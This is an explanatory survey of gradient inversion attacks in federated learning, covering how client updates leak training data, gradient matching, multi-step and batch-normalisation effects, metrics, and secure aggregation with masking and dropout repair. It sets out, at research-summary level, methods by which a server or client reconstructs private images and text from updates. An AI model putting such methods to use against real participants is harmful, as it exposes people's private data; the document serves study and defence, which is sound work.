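# Defences against data reconstruction from gradients in federated learning, and the detection of tampered models

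## How a client's update reveals its training data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. A central server sends the clients the current model. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns only an update, which is the change its data would make to the model. The server combines the updates into a new model and begins another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its best-known procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, where a model could predict which photos people will look at again or which word they will type next.

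Much of the appeal of federated learning was privacy, since users' photos and messages never leave their phones. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. They expected it to contain much less, but that can still be a lot. A footnote in their paper notes that if a model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the update show which words the user typed. They expected dense neural networks to be harder to attack, but acknowledged that attacks were still possible.

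Researchers have since found many such attacks. A reconstruction attack recovers a client's training examples from its update, or from a sum of several clients' updates. Many papers call this gradient inversion.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights w. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are on some examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

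In the simplest federated version, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k computes the gradient gₖ of the average loss on its nₖ examples at the current weights wₜ, and sends it to the server. With n for the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them, the server then sets

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

One step per round means a great many rounds, and a phone's upload connection is slow. FedAvg (federated averaging) therefore lets each client take many steps before it reports. The client starts from its own copy wᵏ of the current weights and repeats

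wᵏ ← wᵏ − η ∇ℓ(wᵏ; b)

for one small batch b of its data after another, where ℓ is the loss on that batch. The server averages what comes back:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wᵏ

If a client takes a single step on all its data, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD, and the server can recover the gradient gₖ by subtracting the old weights from the returned ones and dividing by −η. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. The same calculation then gives the sum of 240 gradients, each of which the client computed at slightly different weights that the server never saw.

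This extra mixing hinders attacks made for FedSGD more than attacks made for FedAvg. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports results for clients that each trained on 50 images of handwritten characters, going through them ten times in batches of five. When the attacker knew the labels, a baseline attack made for FedSGD recovered 8.3% of the images, and an attack made for FedAvg recovered 65.5%.

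### Why a linear layer leaks its input

The cleanest leak comes from the linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, which is among the commonest parts of a neural network. Each neuron in it multiplies every entry of the input x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

a = W·x + b

A neuron computes a = Wx + b, where x is the input, W is the neuron's row of weights and b is its bias. δ is the rate at which the loss changes as a changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is δx and the gradient for b is δ. The update contains both, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, without any search, provided δ is not zero.

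If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and δ is 0.5, the weight gradient is (0.10, 0.45) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the input to a fully connected layer can be recovered in this way, whatever the rest of the network, as long as δ is nonzero for at least one neuron in the layer. δ can be zero for many neurons because most networks pass each neuron's output through a ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron whose output is set to zero contributes nothing to the gradient.

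The division recovers the input to that layer, which may not be the input to the network. In a network built only of linear layers, an attacker can work backwards from layer to layer to the original data. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutions, which scan the image with small filters, and end with a linear layer, so the division recovers a processed summary of the image. Geiping and colleagues note that this summary carries some information about the image, and that the last layer's gradients also reveal the image's label.

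If the client also trains on a second input, (0.6, 0.1), for which the same neuron has δ = 0.25, the weight gradient for that input is (0.15, 0.025). The update contains only the sums over both inputs, (0.25, 0.475) for the weights and 0.75 for the bias. Their quotient is now about (0.33, 0.63), which is two thirds of the first input plus one third of the second. This averaging protects the inputs because the quotient equals neither of them. If the client sends averages instead of sums, the weight and bias gradients both halve and the quotient stays the same.

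Blending protects the inputs only partly, because a layer has many neurons and each gives a different blend. If a second neuron has factors 0.1 and 0.4 for the two inputs, its quotient is (0.52, 0.26). *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that every such quotient is a weighted sum of the inputs whose weights add up to one, though some weights may be negative. All the quotients from a layer therefore lie on one flat surface through the inputs, which in this example is the straight line through (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1). Two different blends determine this line, but not where the inputs lie on it. Still, for a batch of ten photographs with thousands of pixels each, the surface has at most nine dimensions, so an attacker who knows it has far less left to search.

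Silenced neurons help the attacker further. A neuron that responds to only one example in the batch reveals that example unmixed with the others. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that use these two facts together to separate batches of up to 200 examples without interfering in training. The attacks work only if the batch has fewer examples than each input has entries. Photographs and text usually meet that condition, but rows of a table usually do not.

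Averaging over clients has a similar effect to averaging over examples. In the handwriting experiment above, the best attack recovered 65.5% of images from one client's update, 42.1% from the average of two clients' updates, and still 29.7% from the average of four.

### Gradient matching

Where no division will do, an attacker can search. The attacker knows the weights w and has seen the gradient g. It makes up some candidate data, computes the gradient that this data would have produced, and adjusts the data until the two gradients agree. In the notation of Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, the attacker looks for

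x̂ = argmin over x′ of ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

that is, for the candidate x′ whose gradient lies closest to the observed one.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced this gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Starting from random noise, they recovered small images from four standard datasets almost pixel for pixel. From the gradients of BERT, a language model, they recovered sentences taken from a conference website, with a few words wrong. The test conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights, and for the image tests the researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother function because their search needed second derivatives.

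Geiping and colleagues found that the same search failed completely on a realistic trained network. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the example, so their attack matches only the direction. It also favours smooth images over speckled ones, since photographs tend to be smooth. With these changes, they recovered recognisable pictures from the gradients of trained networks up to 152 layers deep.

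They then tried a batch of 100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object in the picture. They were surprised that averaging the gradients obscured some images less than others. In later results, too, an average score over a batch can look reassuring even when one person's photograph is plainly visible.

Gradient matching is not guaranteed to find the right data. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of knowledge (SoK) covering 107 publications from 2016 to 2025, sorts attacks into three categories. Optimisation attacks are gradient matching and its refinements. According to the review, they are highly sensitive to the network, the state of training and the batch size, and FedSGD with small batches is the most exposed case. Generative attacks use an image generator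 to steer the reconstruction towards plausible pictures. They need a surrogate dataset of data resembling the client's, but nobody has systematically measured how close the resemblance must be. Analytic attacks compute the input directly, as in the division above, usually after the server has altered the model to allow this.

Opinions differ on how much these attacks threaten working systems. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) judged gradient matching the most practical type of attack, despite its poor performance, and found analytic attacks easy to detect. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the threat to practical systems is limited. The answer depends heavily on the test conditions. One component of the network needs a separate explanation because it changes what a batch gradient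 contains.

That ingredient is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch. For each feature, it subtracts the batch's mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If three examples have the values 2, 4 and 6 for some feature, the mean is 4 and the middle example normalises to 0. If the 6 is replaced with a 12, the mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to about 4.3, so the middle example normalises to about −0.46, even though its own value is still 4.

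In a network with batch normalization, examples affect one another's gradients, so the batch gradient is no longer the sum of the gradients that each example would have produced alone. The batch normalization layer also keeps running averages of its means and variances, which can help an attacker. Bouros and Liavas explain that some attacks favour candidate images whose statistics match the stored ones. Designers sometimes leave the layer out to protect privacy, which removes this source of information.

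### Who may attack, and what they leave behind

The server receives every update and is the main attacker in the literature that the Salerno group reviewed. The group distinguishes eight threat models, or sets of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do. The distinction that matters for detection is whether the attacker changes anything.

A passive, or honest-but-curious, server follows the protocol but analyses the updates it receives. In the version that Geiping and colleagues assumed, it may store and study each user's updates, but may not redesign the model or send out weights that training did not produce. Clients cannot detect the attack, because they receive the same model an honest server would have sent and the analysis happens on the server's own machines. A client can protect itself only by limiting, before sending an update, what the update contains or who can see it.

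A malicious server can alter the model it sends out so that the returned updates reveal more. For example, it can make a neuron respond to only one example at a time, so that dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that example instead of a blend of several. The client can check for tampering before training, by inspecting the received parameters for patterns that training would not produce (a weight check), and before sending its update, by inspecting its own gradients (a gradient check). Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that tampering gives more accurate reconstructions than passive analysis but is typically easier for clients to detect. Newer attacks are designed to keep the accuracy without the added risk of detection, by making changes that are hard to distinguish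 from ordinary training.

Another client can attack too, and needs no special access. Each participant receives the model before a round and the model after it. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, point out that the difference between the two, divided by the learning rate, is the round's average gradient G. If c clients took part with equal weight, and the attacker's own gradient was h, then

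(cG − h) / (c − 1)

is the average gradient of everyone else. The paper calls its setting FedAvg, but each client sends the gradient of a single step, which makes it FedSGD in the sense used here. Such a client is as invisible as a passive server, since it does only what every honest participant does. It has a harder problem, though, because it never sees any other client's update separately.

Clients can also mount active attacks. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks in which a client sends crafted updates to distort the shared model, or fake clients help a dishonest server to isolate a victim. Crafted updates leave a trace, which the server must look for because it receives them. The survey cites one such attack subtle enough to pass the server's statistical filters.

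### Measuring a reconstruction

Most image studies report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. A higher figure means a closer copy. At 20 decibels the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range from black to white, and at 10 decibels by almost a third.

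Geiping and colleagues compared their attack with the older search of Zhu and colleagues, scoring the reconstructed images in decibels, where a higher score means a closer copy. On a small untrained network, the older search averaged 46.25 decibels, a nearly perfect copy, and the new attack averaged 18.00. On a trained ResNet, a standard type of network for image recognition, the older search dropped to 6.90 and the new attack reached 13.95.

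A higher PSNR can accompany a worse-looking reconstruction. The new attack scored higher on the untrained ResNet, at 19.83, than on the trained one, yet Geiping and colleagues thought the reconstructions from the trained network looked better. A picture that is slightly shifted or has the wrong colours loses many decibels but may still show a recognisable face. Two other measures are designed to be closer to what people see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and reaches 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images through the internal representations of a trained network, and a lower figure means a closer match. Even so, Carletti and colleagues warn in their systematisation that the traditional similarity measures often underestimate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction,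 so a low similarity score is weak evidence that a defence has worked.

For text, the strictest measure is the share of sentences that the attacker recovers exactly. BLEU and ROUGE also measure partial matches. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the reconstruction also occur in the original. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Its score combines the share of the original and the share of the reconstruction that this series covers.

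*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), a paper on federated learning without a central server, includes two reconstructions of the post "Crunch berries! im tired. Who wants to do something tomorrow?" The first lost "im tired" but kept the other eight of the ten words in order and added nothing, for a ROUGE-L of 0.889. The second read "Who wants to do a cranberry crunch tomorrow?" and scored 0.556. BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model, ranked the second higher, at 0.280 against −0.152 for the first. The first plainly reveals more of the post, so ROUGE-L is the better guide here.

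All these measures compare the reconstruction with the original, which only the experimenter has. Diana and colleagues stress that a real attacker must judge the result without it. An attacker can usually tell at a glance whether a reconstructed photograph or sentence is right. With a row of figures from a hospital table, a wrong reconstruction can look just as plausible as a right one, so an attacker may hold correct records without being able to pick them out. Diana and colleagues built their attack, which uses a malicious server, to certify which records it has recovered correctly.

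### The families of defence

Defences differ mainly in where they act. A client can disguise its data before training, or change its update before sending it (gradient perturbation). Ren and Zhang write every gradient perturbation method as a function that replaces the gradient g with some g′. These methods include adding random noise, pruning all but the largest entries, projecting the gradient onto chosen directions, and rounding the numbers more coarsely (quantisation). Perturbation lowers accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise strong enough to stop their attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Differential privacy also uses noise, but calibrates it to guarantee a limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. Either the clients or a server they trust can add this noise. Secure aggregation leaves the updates as they are and uses cryptography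 to show the server only their sum. Weight checks and gradient checks defend against a malicious server by letting a client refuse to take part in a suspicious round. A trusted execution environment is hardware that keeps data hidden from the machine's own operator and can prove which program it runs, so clients do not have to rely on the server's honesty.

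## Attacks tested against realistic client training

Ordinary training makes reconstruction harder, even without a defence, because clients train deep networks on batches of examples, take many steps before they report, and send no labels. Most early attacks were tested under easier conditions, typically with one small image, one step and an untrained network. Several groups have since tested whether a passive server can still reconstruct images when clients train as a hospital or a phone would. All of them let the server see each client's update separately, as it does without secure aggregation.

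### Nine simulated clients

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) simulated nine clients jointly training a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight of the clients held between 8 and 512 images and trained in batches of four or eight. The ninth held a single image, so its update was the gradient of one example. Each client went through its data once per round, for 100 rounds, and the network started from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs.

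The clients also updated their batch normalisation statistics during training, as is normal. Earlier attacks had assumed that these statistics were frozen, and the attack of Geiping and colleagues failed here even against the client with one image. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made reconstruction work again by using the updated running averages, which clients send with their weights, and by starting the search from an average chest X-ray computed from another public dataset.

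Starting the attack from an X-ray makes success harder to judge, because chest X-rays look alike. The average X-ray already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the victim's image. The researchers therefore counted a leak only where the reconstruction resembled the original more than the starting image did. By that standard, only one of the nine clients leaked data, the one with a single image. Late in training, the attack on clients with more images produced convincing X-rays, but none matched an image in the training data.

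### Averaging over a batch

Du and colleagues measured how much protection batch size and image size provide on their own. They ran four attacks on a randomly initialised ResNet-18 after a single training step. They tested batch size with 32 × 32 pixel images in batches of 1 to 100, and resolution with single images of up to 512 × 512. They scored reconstructions by LPIPS and treated an average above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The attacks did well on images smaller than 64 × 64 and on batches of fewer than 30.

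Du and colleagues also counted leaked images individually. Gradient matching exposed 67% of the images in batches of five small photographs, but only 4% in batches of 20. The most vulnerable image in a batch of 20 still leaked 47.5% of the time. An attack that used an image generator recovered the most vulnerable image in 8.75% of trials even from batches of 100, where the average score was well past the 0.1 threshold. Du and colleagues take these figures as support for using the average, but a chance of about one in eleven may still be too high for the person in the photograph.

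Researchers disagree about why averaging protects data. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, some other batch produces the same gradient, and no attacker can tell the two apart. That condition is rarely met in practice. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ResNet-10 has 4.9 million weights, about 48 times the number of pixels in 128 images of handwritten digits. With so many more equations than unknowns, they argue, the true data is very probably the only solution, and attacks fail because the search doesn't find it. Du and colleagues accept that the practical limit lies far below the theoretical one, and attribute this partly to the attacker's limited computing power. If the search is the obstacle, a better search method would raise the practical limit.

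*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that calculates images directly from gradients instead of searching for them. The method borrows from erasure-correcting codes, in which each recovered piece of a message helps to recover the next. A passive attacker recovered the labels and 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from an honestly trained network. Du and colleagues had written that a passive server could use direct calculation only on single images and shallow models. The attack requires FedSGD, in which the client takes just one step.

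Keeping the batch size secret doesn't seem to help much either. Bouros and Liavas found that an attacker who guesses somewhat too high generally gets reconstructions at least as good as before.

### Several local steps

Number the weights within one client's round from w₀, which the server sent, to wₛ, which the client returns after s steps. If bᵢ is the batch that the client uses at weights wᵢ, the update is

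Δw = w₀ − wₛ = η [∇ℓ(w₀; b₀) + ∇ℓ(w₁; b₁) + … + ∇ℓ(wₛ₋₁; bₛ₋₁)]

A single-step attack ignores the hidden intermediate weights and treats the whole sum as a gradient at w₀, although only the first term was computed there.

A model with one weight illustrates the error an attacker makes by treating the average gradient from several steps as the gradient from one. Suppose the model predicts wx for an input x, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is ½(wx − 1)², so the gradient is x(wx − 1). The client's input is 2, w starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first gradient is −2, which moves w to 0.2. The next three gradients are −1.2, −0.72 and −0.432, so the average over four steps is −1.088. At w = 0, an input of 1.088 would give this gradient, so the attacker infers 1.088 instead of 2. After two steps the attacker would infer 1.6, because the error grows as the model learns more during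 the round.

Du and colleagues found that gradient matching produced worse reconstructions within a few local training steps. When a client trained repeatedly on the same four images, the attack's LPIPS score, where higher means a worse reconstruction, rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. When the client used a fresh batch of four at each step, the score passed 0.1 at the third step. Telling the attacker the client's batch size made almost no difference. After ten steps, the score was 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it. Du and colleagues add that real clients often hold thousands of examples and take far more than ten steps.

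An attack may get round the problem by finding weights at which the true input's gradient equals the average. In the one-weight model, this happens at w = 0.228, between the starting weight of 0 and the final weight of 0.435, where the gradient is −1.088. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, 2023) introduced an attack that searches for the data and, at the same time, for such a point on the straight line between the two sets of weights the server knows. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the line with a curve, and *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) combines the straight-line version with a generative image model.

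A point like this always exists for a single weight, but it may not exist for millions of weights, because the point that suits one may not suit another. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) therefore average the gradient over several points along a curve. They tested the idea using the real data and all the hidden weights, and measured how far the direction of each gradient differed from that of the true average, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. After 100 steps, the best single point the client had passed through scored 0.0242, while an average over two points on a fitted curve scored 0.0079. After 250 steps, the scores were 0.0446 and 0.0136. The best single point had also moved from 44% to 71% of the way along the path, so an attacker can't fix its position in advance.

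Reconstruction improved accordingly. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for small colour photographs (CIFAR-100) and handwritten characters (FEMNIST).

| Attack | Photographs, 100 steps | Photographs, 250 steps | Characters, 100 steps | Characters, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step matching (Geiping and colleagues) | 15.01 | 12.28 | 17.09 | 13.64 |
| One point on a line (*Surrogate Model Extension*) | 21.88 | 18.26 | 22.27 | 21.35 |
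| One point on a curve (Xia and colleagues) | 25.77 | 20.29 | 24.06 | 23.14 |
| Several points on a curve (Ghosh and Bhattacharya) | 26.52 | 23.20 | 25.34 | 24.37 |

After 250 training steps on photographs, single-step matching reconstructs the typical pixel with an error of about 24% of the full range, while the new attack reduces the error to about 7%. So taking many steps does not by itself protect a client. But the networks in this test had only four layers, the images were at most 32 pixels wide, and the 250 steps were 50 passes over the same data. The experiment doesn't cover a hospital that takes 250 steps over 250 different batches, which would give the attacker far more unknowns to solve for.

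Fan and colleagues tested their attack in conditions closer to realistic client training. Clients fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-10 on microscope slides of lung and colon tissue, at 224 × 224 pixels, with a new batch of 16 at every step. The attack matches only the largest entries of the gradient and smooths the search. The PSNR of its reconstructions was 18.40 after one local step and 13.55 after twelve, a full pass over each client's data. Three volunteers compared reconstructions with originals and found strong overlap in content for 20.4% of images, against 0.35% for an earlier attack that used knowledge of the clients' data distribution. Overlap in content on a tissue slide is a looser test than recognising a face, but a fifth of the images is hard to dismiss. The extra steps also reduced the model's accuracy, from about 90% with one local step to about 85% with twelve.

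More steps don't even hinder every attack. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), clients adapted a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, by training only a small number of its weights. Each client held 16 images and took between two and eight steps. One attack that used an image generator got better as the steps increased, and another got worse by a statistically insignificant amount. (Whether local steps undo a malicious server's tampering is a separate question, which comes up later with an attack called SEER.)

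### Missing labels and batch statistics

Unknown labels are a weak obstacle to an attacker, because the gradient of a classifier's last layer usually reveals them. For a single example, the gradient of the layer's bias for each class is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, the gradient is (0.2, 0.5, −0.7), and the negative entry marks the label. Averaging over examples makes the labels harder to recover when several examples share a class, but attackers can still estimate the number of examples in each class from the size of the entries.

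In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the labels, citing work by Huang and colleagues (2021) on what attacks assume. To make failed attacks more informative, they started from the easiest conditions for the attacker, with one image, one training step and extensive tuning of the attack. The exception was one test on batches of 16. Most of the group work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software.

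Much of their study concerns batch normalisation. In training mode, it uses the current batch's statistics, which makes reconstruction harder because every change to a candidate image also changes the statistics used to normalise it. In inference mode, which clients would normally use only to make predictions, it uses stored averages and reduces to a fixed scaling and shift.

The attacker can often calculate those statistics. By default, the layer's new running average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's value. If the server sent a mean of 4.0 and the client returns 4.2, the batch's mean was 10 × 4.2 − 9 × 4.0 = 6.0. On a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 small photographs, this calculation raised the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low, and the researchers judged success partly by eye. The calculation is exact only for a single step, because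 over several steps the running average mixes several batches. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also lost accuracy over several steps.

In the same experiment, the attack worked on a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution but failed on one that normalises afterwards, although the two have the same depth, width and capacity. When clients trained the second version in inference mode, the attack worked on it too.

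Valadi and colleagues then attacked YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, three networks that locate objects in an image. All three resisted the attack in training mode, even with one image per update. To find out why, the researchers moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. They found that the gradient match does not guide a search from noise towards the true image, because a random step improved the match more than the step towards the image in 97% of comparisons for YOLOv8-nano, 88% for RetinaNet and 91% for DETR.

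With YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the attack recovered a faint but visible image, but only when the attacker calculated in double precision. In ordinary precision it produced a uniform grey or coloured field, because the quantity being minimised varied by only about one part in ten billion along the path. Similar rounding errors may explain some of the failed attacks that earlier studies took as evidence of safety.

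### Depth, design and the stage of training

Valadi and colleagues also attacked five modern classifiers at the standard ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224, again with one image and one step. They picked the most vulnerable of five candidate photographs and ran 30 attacks on each network. The attacks recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, a type of vision transformer. They produced faint colours for its successor SwinV2-T and for ConvNeXt-T, and almost pure noise for MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. When the researchers added a second image to the batch, the attacks on Swin-T failed too. But the attacks produced accurate reconstructions from both Swin networks once the researchers had adapted the networks' first layers to 32-pixel images, the size most attack papers use.

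Depth alone explains little of this. Fan and colleagues got slightly better reconstructions from a 34-layer ResNet than from a 10-layer one, at 18.92 decibels against 17.73. Du and colleagues point to skip connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, letting gradients reach the early layers more directly. Removing any one of them from a ResNet made the attack much less effective. Du and colleagues also found that an attacker can get better reconstructions by matching only part of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, matching the gradients of a single early block, which holds 2.27% of the weights, lowered the LPIPS from 0.205 to 0.088.

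That matters for the walk from noise to the true image, which tests only whether matching the whole gradient can guide a search. Matching a well-chosen part of the gradient might still work even if matching all of it fails.

Studies disagree about when in training attacks work best, so a client would be unwise to treat late rounds as safe. Du and colleagues trained nine networks from scratch for 100 rounds and found them vulnerable mainly at the start. For VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who used a pretrained network and its normalisation statistics, got better images in late rounds than in early ones. Fan and colleagues found random weights easier to attack than pretrained ones, but saw little change after the first several rounds. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues attribute the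 sensitivity to starting weights mainly to changes in how many gradient entries are near zero, and propose an attack that copes with these changes.

### How much to rely on these obstacles

Du and colleagues call passive attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Valadi and colleagues conclude that gradient matching without a learned image prior is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern networks tuned for performance. That seems right for large image models with plenty of local data. None of the attacks above recovers photographs from a full-sized modern network after a client has taken hundreds of steps over fresh data. The conclusion doesn't extend to text, because language models leak data in other ways.

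Still, engineers choose the batch size, the number of local steps and the order of the layers for speed and accuracy, not privacy, and may change them for the same reasons. Single-step training is also used outside the laboratory. Fan and colleagues reviewed federated learning studies and software and found that one step per round and one pass over the local data were the two most common choices. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack exploits clients that take one step.

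Valadi and colleagues reply that attacks have stagnated. They argue that the matching objective has barely changed in seven years because the gradients of complex models don't contain enough recoverable information. This is plausible for the detectors they tested but less convincing as a forecast, since the path integral and the attack based on erasure codes both made progress by changing what the attacker computes.

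Too much caution can also hold back useful projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that patient data might be reconstructed from the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues cite this case as a reason to assess the risk properly, though the project used tables of patient data and their experiments used images. They also exclude many hospital imaging systems from their reassuring conclusion, because these systems often use small networks, low-resolution images and normalisation before each convolution, which are close to the settings in which their own attack worked.

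## Secure aggregation and servers that send different models to different clients

Every attack in the previous section started from one client's update. Secure aggregation hides that update from the server, which learns only the sum of the updates from all clients in a round. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), and many later protocols modify it. The way it masks updates is sound, but clients remain vulnerable because the server chooses the model they use to compute those updates.

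### Masks that cancel in the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its value before sending it and the other subtracts it, so the masks vanish when the server adds everything up. If client i holds the value vᵢ and shares the mask mᵢⱼ with client j, it sends

yᵢ = vᵢ + Σ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ mᵢⱼ − Σ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ mⱼᵢ

All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so it wraps round like the hours on a clock. In an example with modulus 32, clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 10, clients 1 and 3 share 5, and clients 2 and 3 share 20.

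- Client 1 sends 4 + 10 + 5 = 19.
- Client 2 sends 7 − 10 + 20 = 17.
- Client 3 sends 1 − 5 − 20 = −24, which is 8 modulo 32.

The server adds 19, 17 and 8 to get 44, which is 12 modulo 32. This matches the true sum, 4 + 7 + 1. The 19 alone reveals nothing about client 1's value, because each value from 0 to 31 has exactly one total mask that would produce 19, and all masks are equally likely.

A real update has millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. So each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same long series of numbers with a pseudorandom generator. They agree on the seed through Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each client combines its own private key with the other's public key. The server relays the public keys but can't compute the seed from them. It could still create fake clients and distribute keys for them, so the protocol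 assumes an independent registry that authenticates every client's key.

### Dropouts, and a server that lies about them

Phones sometimes lose their connection. If client 3 disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server holds only 19 and 17. These add up to 4 modulo 32 instead of the correct 11, because the total still includes the masks 5 and 20, which client 3 should have subtracted.

The clients prepare for dropouts with secret sharing. Before sending anything else, each client splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other client. To share the number 7 so that any two clients can recover it, a client picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at zero, say 7 + 3x, and hands out the points at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. (The actual scheme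 does this modulo a large prime, usually with a higher threshold and a curve instead of a line.) When client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of its key. The server uses them to work out the masks 5 and 20, then subtracts both from 36 to get 11.

A dishonest server can exploit this repair. Suppose client 1 sends its 19, but the server claims that client 1 dropped out. The other clients would then help reveal the masks 10 and 5, and the server would compute 19 − 15 = 4, which is client 1's value.

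Each client therefore adds another random mask, known only to itself, and splits the seed of this mask into shares as well. If client 1's individual mask is 9, it sends 28. The other clients will release shares of either the key behind a client's pairwise masks or the seed behind its individual mask, but never both. If the server reports a client missing, they release shares of the key, so a server that lies about client 1 gets 28 − 15 = 13 and would still need the 9 to recover the client's value. If the server reports a client present, they release shares of the seed, and the pairwise masks cancel in the sum as before.

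A server might also tell half the clients that client 1 is missing and the other half that it is present, and collect both kinds of share. In the version designed for malicious servers, the clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures before they release any shares. That version stays secure as long as fewer than a third of the clients collude with the server. However, the clients don't compare the models they have received.

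### What the proof guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a server running the protocol learns nothing about the clients' values beyond what it could work out from the sum. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, stress how limited this guarantee is. The sum itself can reveal individual values, even when the protocol works correctly. For example, if three clients each hold a 0 or a 1 and the sum is 3, the server can infer that each client holds a 1.

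The proof also takes the clients' values as given, as if the server had no influence over them.

According to Pasquini and colleagues, people who add secure aggregation to federated learning generally expect that summing the clients' updates will blur the individual examples. If an example is recovered anyway, nobody should be able to tell which client it came from.

How much blurring to expect from an honest server's sum is a question that Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, tried to answer with information theory. They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For one round of FedSGD with N clients, each using a batch of B examples, they proved under certain assumptions that the sum reveals at most

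C·d\*/((N − 1)B) + (d\*/2)·log(N/(N − 1))

bits about any one client's update. Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which the clients' gradients vary, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed.

The term with the logarithm is the standard formula for the information that gets through a noisy channel, with one client's gradient as the signal and the other N − 1 gradients as the noise. This term is half a bit per direction with two clients, 0.037 bits with 20 and 0.007 bits with 100. The other term allows for gradients that aren't normally distributed, and it shrinks as more examples enter the sum. Both terms fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, and their total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Clients who collude with the server don't count towards N, because the server can subtract their updates.

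A small number of bits per direction can still add up. With 20 clients and gradients that vary in 10,000 directions, the logarithmic term alone allows 370 bits per round.

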